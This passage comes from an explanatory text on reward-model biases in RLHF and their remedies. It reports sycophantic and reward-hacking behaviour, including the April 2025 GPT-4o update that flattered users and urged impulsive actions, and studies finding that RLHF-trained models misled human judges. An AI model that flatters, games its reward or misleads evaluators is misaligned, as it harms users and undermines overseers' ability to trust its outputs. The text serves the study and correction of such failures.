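Filtering can remove scattered mistakes, because most of the other labels contradict them, but it does much less to correct a bias that the labellers share. Suppose that 70 per cent of people prefer a short answer to a long one on its merits, but in 40 per cent of comparisons the labeller picks the longer answer regardless of merit. The short answer then wins only 0.7 · 0.6 = 42 per cent of the labels.

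The table compares this bias with random error, in which the same 40 per cent of labellers toss a coin. It also includes a second pair, in which the long answer is the better one:

| Labels | Wins for the better answer if it is short | Fitted gap | Wins for the better answer if it is long | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the merits | 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 40% toss a coin | 62% | 0.49 | 62% | 0.49 |
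| 40% pick the longer answer | 42% | −0.32 | 82% | 1.52 |

Coin tossing shrinks both gaps equally. The length bias reverses one and exaggerates the other.

If the careless labellers all pick the longer answer, more labels make the wrong order more certain. The majority favours the better short answer only about 5 per cent of the time with 101 labels, and less than one time in a million with 1,001. If the careless labellers toss coins instead, the majority of 101 labels favours the better answer over 99 per cent of the time.

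As the bias grows, close preferences reverse first. A 70 per cent preference reverses once the bias determines 29 per cent of comparisons, but a 90 per cent preference doesn't reverse until the bias determines 44 per cent. Testing the reward model on held-out labels doesn't expose the problem, because those labels have the same bias. On the first pair, a reward model that ranks the short answer first agrees with 42 per cent of the labels, while one that ranks the long answer first agrees with 58 per cent.

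### What labellers favour besides quality

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence of such biases. Annotators in several projects tended to choose the longer answer. Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preference. Other studies found that raters mark down expressions of uncertainty and miss more factual errors when the text sounds assertive.

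Length is the easiest of these biases to measure, but annotators are partly right to prefer longer answers, which often contain more useful information. When Bu and colleagues balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data, the reward model's accuracy fell by 3.2 points. Its failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators had favoured the longer answer. A remedy therefore has to reduce the reward for length itself without removing the reward for the useful information that longer answers contain.

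### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. According to the company, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a few days later and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

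The update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In its second account, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first account, OpenAI says only that the update relied too much on short-term feedback.

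Neither account gives the weights of the reward signals, but an invented example shows how a modest change could matter. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0 and 1. The flattering answer gets the higher total once the thumbs signal makes up more than about 29 per cent of the weight.

Contractors usually compare answers to somebody else's question, whereas users who give a thumbs rating are judging an answer to their own question and are the ones being flattered.

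OpenAI's checks missed the sycophancy for different reasons. The automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which let a small share of users try the new model, people seemed to like it. OpenAI says these tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. It had also trained the update on thumbs ratings, so good A/B results were weak evidence that the update was an improvement.

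Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which their instructions did not mention. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, ChatGPT's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

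OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B results are good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, for some releases, to let volunteers try the model first. These changes would help detect a biased reward. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to change the training by giving long-term user satisfaction much more weight. OpenAI did not say in either account whether it kept the thumbs signal.

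### What outsiders could verify

The technology site MacStories, in its own *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, describes GPT-4o agreeing with users when they would normally expect some resistance, and cites examples gathered by the developer Simon Willison and the academic Ethan Mollick. It also suggests that a change in the system prompt may have caused the behaviour, whereas OpenAI mentions a prompt change only as part of the fix.

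Willison called the first account "relatively thin". The second has more detail, but nobody outside OpenAI could examine the reward signals or the A/B results. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no training run that left out only the thumbs signal, which would have isolated that signal's effect. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a later article from DeepLearning.AI, makes the explanation sound firmer than it was. It says that the thumbs signal weakened the other rewards, whereas OpenAI attributed this to all the changes together. The case is therefore better evidence that a sycophantic model can pass tests based on user approval than that thumbs ratings caused the sycophancy.

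### Pairing answers with unrelated prompts

Some remedies add training pairs in which the biased feature no longer predicts the winner. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) builds such pairs using answers written for other prompts. The paper distinguishes how well an answer meets its prompt from artifacts, features such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase that do not depend on the prompt. In ordinary preference data both answers are on topic, so a reward model can do well by judging artifacts and ignoring the prompt. If the longer answer won 80 per cent of pairs, a model that always picked the longer answer would be right 80 per cent of the time.

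For each prompt, the method draws two other examples at random from the dataset. This gives six answers, two written for the prompt and four written for other prompts, and 14 new pairs:

- An answer written for the prompt beats an answer written for another prompt (eight pairs).
- Two answers written for other prompts tie (six pairs).

The first rule applies even to the answer that lost the original comparison, on the assumption that it was at least a reasonable response.

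Adding ties can reduce the length bias in the earlier example. Suppose the short answer is better in half of the original pairs and the long one in the other half. A reward model that adds a score for merit to a score for length would fit the biased labels with 0.60 points for merit and 0.92 for length, so it would rank a long answer above a better short one. Adding six ties for every original pair, with the same difference in length, reduces the length score to about 0.12 and the merit score to 0.49. The model then ranks the better short answer higher, with a predicted win rate of 59 per cent.

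A neural network is more flexible than this. The biased labels remain in the data, and the network could fit both the old and new pairs by learning to favour length only when both answers are on topic. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that the new pairs remove the influence of artifacts, but it does not seem to rule this out.

They started with 700,000 preference pairs and trained an ordinary reward model based on Gemma-2-9B. They then tested it on half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. These came to about 1.7 million pairs, roughly a third of those tested. Retraining on the old and new pairs together gave the robust reward model (RRM):

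| Measure | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 80.6 | 84.2 |
| RewardBench, hard chat questions | 51.5 | 65.6 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| DPO policy, length-adjusted win rate | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| DPO policy, unadjusted win rate | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| DPO policy, characters per answer | 2,416 | 1,723 |

The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2. The policy's answers became 29 per cent shorter, while its unadjusted win rate rose by only 2 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning scores fell because artifacts matter less in mathematics and coding.

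Leaving out the ties lowered the adjusted win rate only slightly, to 51.7 per cent, so the pairs won by on-topic answers seem to account for most of the effect. This may be because the filter kept pairs that the first reward model had misjudged, which probably included many long but irrelevant answers that the model had overrated.

In another test, the researchers planted a bias by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10 per cent of the preferred answers, then trained both kinds of reward model on the altered data. When the phrase appeared at random among new answers, best-of-n sampling was less likely to select an answer containing it with RRM than with the other model. The phrase has no value, so any preference for it is clearly a bias, but it is also the kind of bias that the method suits best.

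Bias toward agreeing with the user is harder to remove, because whether an answer agrees depends on what the user said. An answer that endorses a user's bad plan is relevant to that user's prompt and irrelevant to most others, so the pairing rules count it as a good match. RRM might reduce the reward for a stock compliment, but it does not clearly protect against the kind of agreement seen in GPT-4o.

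### Changing one quality at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also create pairs that differ mainly in one quality. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

1. A language model lists the qualities that matter in an answer, such as accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to raise or lower one of them, changing as little else as possible. An improved version beats the original, and the original beats a worsened version.
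3. The method attaches both the original and the rewritten pairs to unrelated questions and labels them as ties.
4. A filter keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.

For example, the language model might change one date in a good answer about the French Revolution. The two versions have the same length and tone, so only the date can explain the label. Other rewrites have side effects. Making an explanation clearer, for instance, may also make it longer. The tie on an unrelated question is meant to teach the reward model not to value the extra length in itself.

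Ordinary pairs use the Bradley–Terry loss. For a tie, with d as the difference between the two scores, the loss is

tie loss = −½ · [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. (The paper prints the term with the opposite sign, which would reward large differences, but the explanation makes the intention clear.)

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the language model that named the qualities and rewrote the answers. These are average RewardBench scores for the Bradley–Terry versions:

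| Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |

Crome's largest gains over RRM were in safety and reasoning. It scored lower than RRM on hard chat questions with two of the three base models.

The team also used reWordBench, which changes the wording or adds irrelevant text without altering which answer is better. A version of Crome that compares two answers directly did best on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Its accuracy was still 19.8 per cent lower than on RewardBench, while RRM's was 21.5 per cent lower. Crome was more accurate overall but only slightly less sensitive to irrelevant changes.

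Crome still beat RRM on RewardBench, 85.2 to 82.5, when Gemma-3-27B, a smaller open model, did the rewriting. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on Gemini. Some of it may still come from the rewriting model's knowledge, since even Gemma-3-27B was three times the size of the reward model.

Lamparth and colleagues also review results for policies trained with such reward models. A DPO policy trained with a later version of Crome had a length-adjusted win rate of 59.9 per cent, compared with 52.4 per cent for ordinary training. In a 2026 experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding counterexample pairs raised a 3-billion-parameter PPO policy's length-adjusted win rate from 19.0 to 37.2 per cent and shortened its answers. Neither team reported the uncertainty in its results.

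### When one bias replaces another

Removing the reward for one feature can make a policy rely more on another. Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated this by subtracting a length penalty from the score of a Skywork-Reward-V2 model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using four random seeds for each penalty:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 204 | 170 |
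| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only that would have thought the penalty harmless. Confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the original model's level when training left out the penalty, so ordinary reinforcement learning did not cause the changes in them.

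Lamparth and colleagues argue that confidence rose because the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words, and because reward models already favour confident answers. Accuracy could also have fallen simply because the penalty removed useful reasoning or information along with padding.

They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably separate a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or goes too far. The same corrected reward model can lead to any of these outcomes, depending on the reference policy. To tell them apart, a developer has to train a policy, or at least use best-of-n sampling, and measure its quality along with several possible biases. None of the 30 published projects they reviewed reported enough to confirm success. RRM's tests measured only length in this way, and Crome's only length and refusals.

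Making scores independent of length is not enough either. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) changes the reward model's internal representation instead of its data. The model's average scores for preferred solutions to mathematics problems then hardly varied with length (standard deviation 0.03). But if the longer solutions were better, they should have scored higher.

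### Naming what should count

A length penalty requires the developer to name the bias. With Crome, the developer doesn't have to, but a language model has to list the qualities that deserve credit. If it listed a supportive tone, the rewritten pairs could teach the reward model to prefer flattery. RRM needs no list, but its pairing rules still assume that responses should be judged by their relevance to the prompt.

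*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) makes these choices explicit with a reward model that gives each named behaviour its own weight. The researchers fitted the weights to labels from Gemma, which was following Anthropic's written principles for its model Claude. Those principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, but the fitted weight for sycophancy was positive. Penalising sycophancy made the reward model's ratings depend much less on whether users said they liked or disliked the content. The researchers also tried a general constraint, under which almost no desirable behaviour can have a negative weight and no undesirable behaviour can have a positive one. It is harder for this kind of reward model to learn a bias that depends on information outside its list of behaviours, so it gives some protection even against biases that nobody has named.

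Developers may not be able to remove a bias even after they identify it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) identifies and removes a direction in a reward model's internal representation that separates agreement with a user's suggested answer from disagreement. The researchers measured how often a reward model switched from preferring the correct answer to preferring the one the user suggested. For an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on BigBench questions, this rate fell from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent. For an Allen Institute model on school mathematics, it rose from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent. Agreement is correct when the user is right, so a correction that targets agreement alone doesn't distinguish those cases from the ones where the user is wrong.

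## Collecting new labels on the trained model's answers

Cleaning or rebalancing a dataset corrects the scores of answers like those already in it. In the three-answer prompt, 1,000 preference pairs sampled from the reference policy contain, on average, about 2 exploits among their 2,000 answers. There is a 14 per cent chance that they contain none, in which case even perfect labels could leave the exploit's score at 5.

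Training against a faulty reward model is an efficient way to find its faults, provided that people then check the trained policy's answers. After training at β = 1, the policy gives the exploit 8.1 per cent of the time, so 1,000 new pairs contain about 162 exploits. People would have to label about 81,000 pairs of the reference policy's answers to find as many.

### The loop

Iterated RLHF repeats the following steps:

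1. Train the policy against the current reward model.
2. Sample pairs of answers from the trained policy.
3. Have people label them.
4. Refit the reward model, usually on the old and new labels together.
5. Train the policy again, starting from the reference policy or from the latest one.

In the example, about 149 of the 1,000 new pairs compare the exploit with another answer. If the labellers judge by the true reward, the exploit loses about 123 of these comparisons, which is enough data to estimate its score as −1, give or take 0.2. Retraining from the reference policy at β = 1 then gives a true reward of 0.64, up from 0.51. The developer can also safely weaken the penalty. At β = 0.5, the true reward is 0.83 with the new reward model, compared with −0.75 with the old one.

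One round of labelling may not find every exploit. Suppose a second exploit also scores 5 but has a reference probability of only 1 in 100,000. It would appear once or twice in the first batch of new answers. When training resumes at β = 0.5 with the first exploit corrected, the second exploit's probability rises to 5.8 per cent, and the next batch contains about 117 examples of it.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a run that retrained the reward model 19 times on fresh human labels and paused whenever the labels fell behind schedule. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives another reason to collect new labels: a trained policy produces mostly high-scoring answers, so labels on them teach the reward model to distinguish good answers from very good ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred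 the resulting models to ones trained on a fixed dataset, though the new models also had about 20 per cent more data and better training settings. According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations still collect their labels only once.

### Reweighting the old labels instead

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited labels on the reference policy's answers may not be enough. A reward model that can't match human preferences everywhere has to compromise, and fitting makes it most accurate on the answers that are common in its data. Once the policy has moved, other answers are common, and a different compromise would be better. (If the reward model could represent human preferences exactly, unlimited data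 would solve the problem.)

They consider new labels too slow and expensive, so they reweight the old ones. They multiply each pair's loss by the ratio of the two answers' joint probability under the trained policy to their joint probability under the reference policy. In the three-answer prompt, a label that compares the exploit with the good answer would count about 120 times as much. They report better policies than standard PPO in summarisation and chat. But reweighting adds no information about the exploit, and if there are only two such labels and one is wrong, it magnifies the mistake.

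### Four rounds with a gold reward model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is the most systematic test of the loop. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the labellers. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). Most configurations used eight random seeds.

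In the first round, the gold reward collapsed and fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those divergences if the policy restarted from the SFT model each round, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards had narrowed. For most methods, the gains levelled off after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every design.

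Average scores showed only part of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round, though fastest in the first.

Training on the pooled labels from all rounds worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Training on only the latest 1,000 pairs was less effective but still much better than stopping after one round. It used no more labels than the first reward model, so the improvement must have come from labelling different answers. The further gain from pooling is harder to interpret because the pooled dataset was four times as large by the fourth round. A run with 4,000 labels on the SFT model's answers would have separated the effect of having more labels from the effect of labelling different answers.

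Keeping old labels can also prevent a corrected error from returning. In the three-answer prompt, the policy retrained at β = 1 gives the exploit about once in 4,600 answers, so the next 1,000 pairs probably contain none. A reward model trained on those pairs alone would again have no labels to determine the exploit's score.

The team also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their parameters. At 70 million parameters, none of these methods clearly improved on using the latest reward model alone. At 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest both came close to pooling the labels, but both require running every reward model throughout training.

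**Where to start the policy.** Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Long training had made their answers less varied, so the next round had fewer kinds of answer to reinforce. Their KL penalty also measured distance from the latest starting point, so drift accumulated over the rounds, as it does when a developer resets the reference policy without new labels.

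Restarting is safe but limited because each round discards the progress of the last. A compromise was to start from an average of the previous round's initial and final parameters. Results improved steadily, though this could not fix the worst runs. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the compromise might eventually match restarting, but they did not run enough rounds to find out.

Theory also does not guarantee that repeated rounds of labeling and retraining will converge. The standard convergence result assumes that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's answers only slightly, but PPO can turn a small change in scores into a very different policy.

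### Fifteen versions with human annotators

Meta has run a much larger version of the loop. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared answers by how engaging they were, and live tests measured how much people used each version. Engagement is a questionable proxy for what is good for users, but the project shows how quickly a reward model goes out of date.

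The table gives the accuracy of four reward models on four batches of human labels from 2024. Each model's training data included all batches up to the date shown:

| Trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
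| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each model was only moderately better than chance on the next batch, and adding that batch to the training data restored the model's accuracy without reducing it on earlier batches. On labels from live conversations with the annotators, accuracy on future batches was even lower, between 50 and 55 per cent. Users, characters and product features changed between batches along with the policy, so the drop can't all be due to training.

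New labels could also target a known fault, such as the reward model's preference for English answers to users who wrote in Hindi. The team collected extra preference pairs to correct this, along with new SFT and DPO examples, and the rate of wrong-language replies fell from 75 to 1.5 per cent on a set of difficult cases.

Of the eight versions released after the public launch, only version 12 failed to increase engagement. In its live test, the depth of engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. On prompts from real users, the reward model had scored its answers above those of the previous version 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. There was a warning before release, because on prompts from internal testing the reward model had scored version 12 higher only 43.7 per cent of the time.

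Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65 per cent as a sign of overoptimisation, and the next three versions did better. The threshold is based mainly on one failure and would need to be reset for another reward model. But that failure shows that a developer who regularly collects new labels still has to limit how far the policy moves in each round.

Some unwanted behaviors also persist with a corrected reward model. When the team removed all emojis from answers before scoring them, the policy's emoji use still more than doubled in 120 training steps, because the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

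### Getting more from each label

The loop needs fewer labels if it updates often and selects pairs well. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested this at Google DeepMind on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their method updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predict which answer in each possible pair would win. The method requests a label for the pair on which these predictions vary most.

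In the three-answer prompt, a random pair of answers from the policy trained at β = 1 has a 16 per cent chance of containing the exploit. A set of 16 answers has a 74 per cent chance, so the exploit would be labelled much more often. As with any ensemble, this works only if the networks disagree about the exploit.

The method matched a policy trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance, using fewer than 20,000 labels. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this extrapolates far beyond their data. The labels came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, which made the test less demanding than it would have been with human labellers.

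Frequent updates made earlier online methods deteriorate sharply after an initial improvement. The team prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every answer. They report that the constant worked better than lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy.

### When the exploit fools the labellers

New labels correct an exploit only as far as labellers recognise it, so repeated rounds leave in place the exploits that nobody notices. Suppose labellers judge the exploit in the three-answer prompt as though its true reward were 1.5. The new labels would lower its score from 5 to 1.5, and its probability at β = 0.5 would fall from 86 to 0.6 per cent. But it would still be the highest-scoring answer, so strong enough training would still lead the model to give it.

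In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to measure this effect by giving people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's output was correct. After RLHF, the models were more convincing but no more accurate, and the judges' error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent on questions about a story and from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent on programming problems.

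These figures probably overstate the problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training pipeline had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and persuasion was the main way left to earn reward.

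When they gave both models the full story and switched to a newer Llama model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training and the reward hacking disappeared. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so their work weakens the programming result but does not refute it. They still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their results suggest that labellers and reward models need enough information to check an answer.

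### Delay and cost

Labels can be cheap, as they were in the Skywork project, but time is a bigger constraint because training has to wait for them. At the pace of Skywork's annotators, the 20,000 labels in the DeepMind experiment would take seven to ten weeks, with over 300 updates during that time. More annotators would shorten this, but they would have to be available whenever the policy changed. Each round also repeats the training. Even with the very small models used by Wolf and colleagues, four rounds took about 35 hours per seed on one high-end GPU.

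Checking whether a round has helped can require better labels than the training does. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. The trained reward model and an untrained baseline both had an accuracy of 59 to 60 per cent when measured against single labels. On the pairs where all three annotators agreed, training had raised accuracy from about 67 to 71 per cent.

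User reactions arrive sooner and cost almost nothing to collect. But Nie and colleagues found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so they did not train the policy directly on these reactions. The GPT-4o update used the same kind of feedback.

Some exploits will reach users before a labeller sees them. Meta usually tests a new version live on about 10 per cent of users for a week, which limited the damage from version 12 but did not prevent it. Rare exploits are harder to catch in advance. If a released model produces one in every 100,000 answers, a batch of 1,000 labelled pairs has only a 2 per cent chance of containing it, while a service that gives a million answers a day would produce it about ten times daily.
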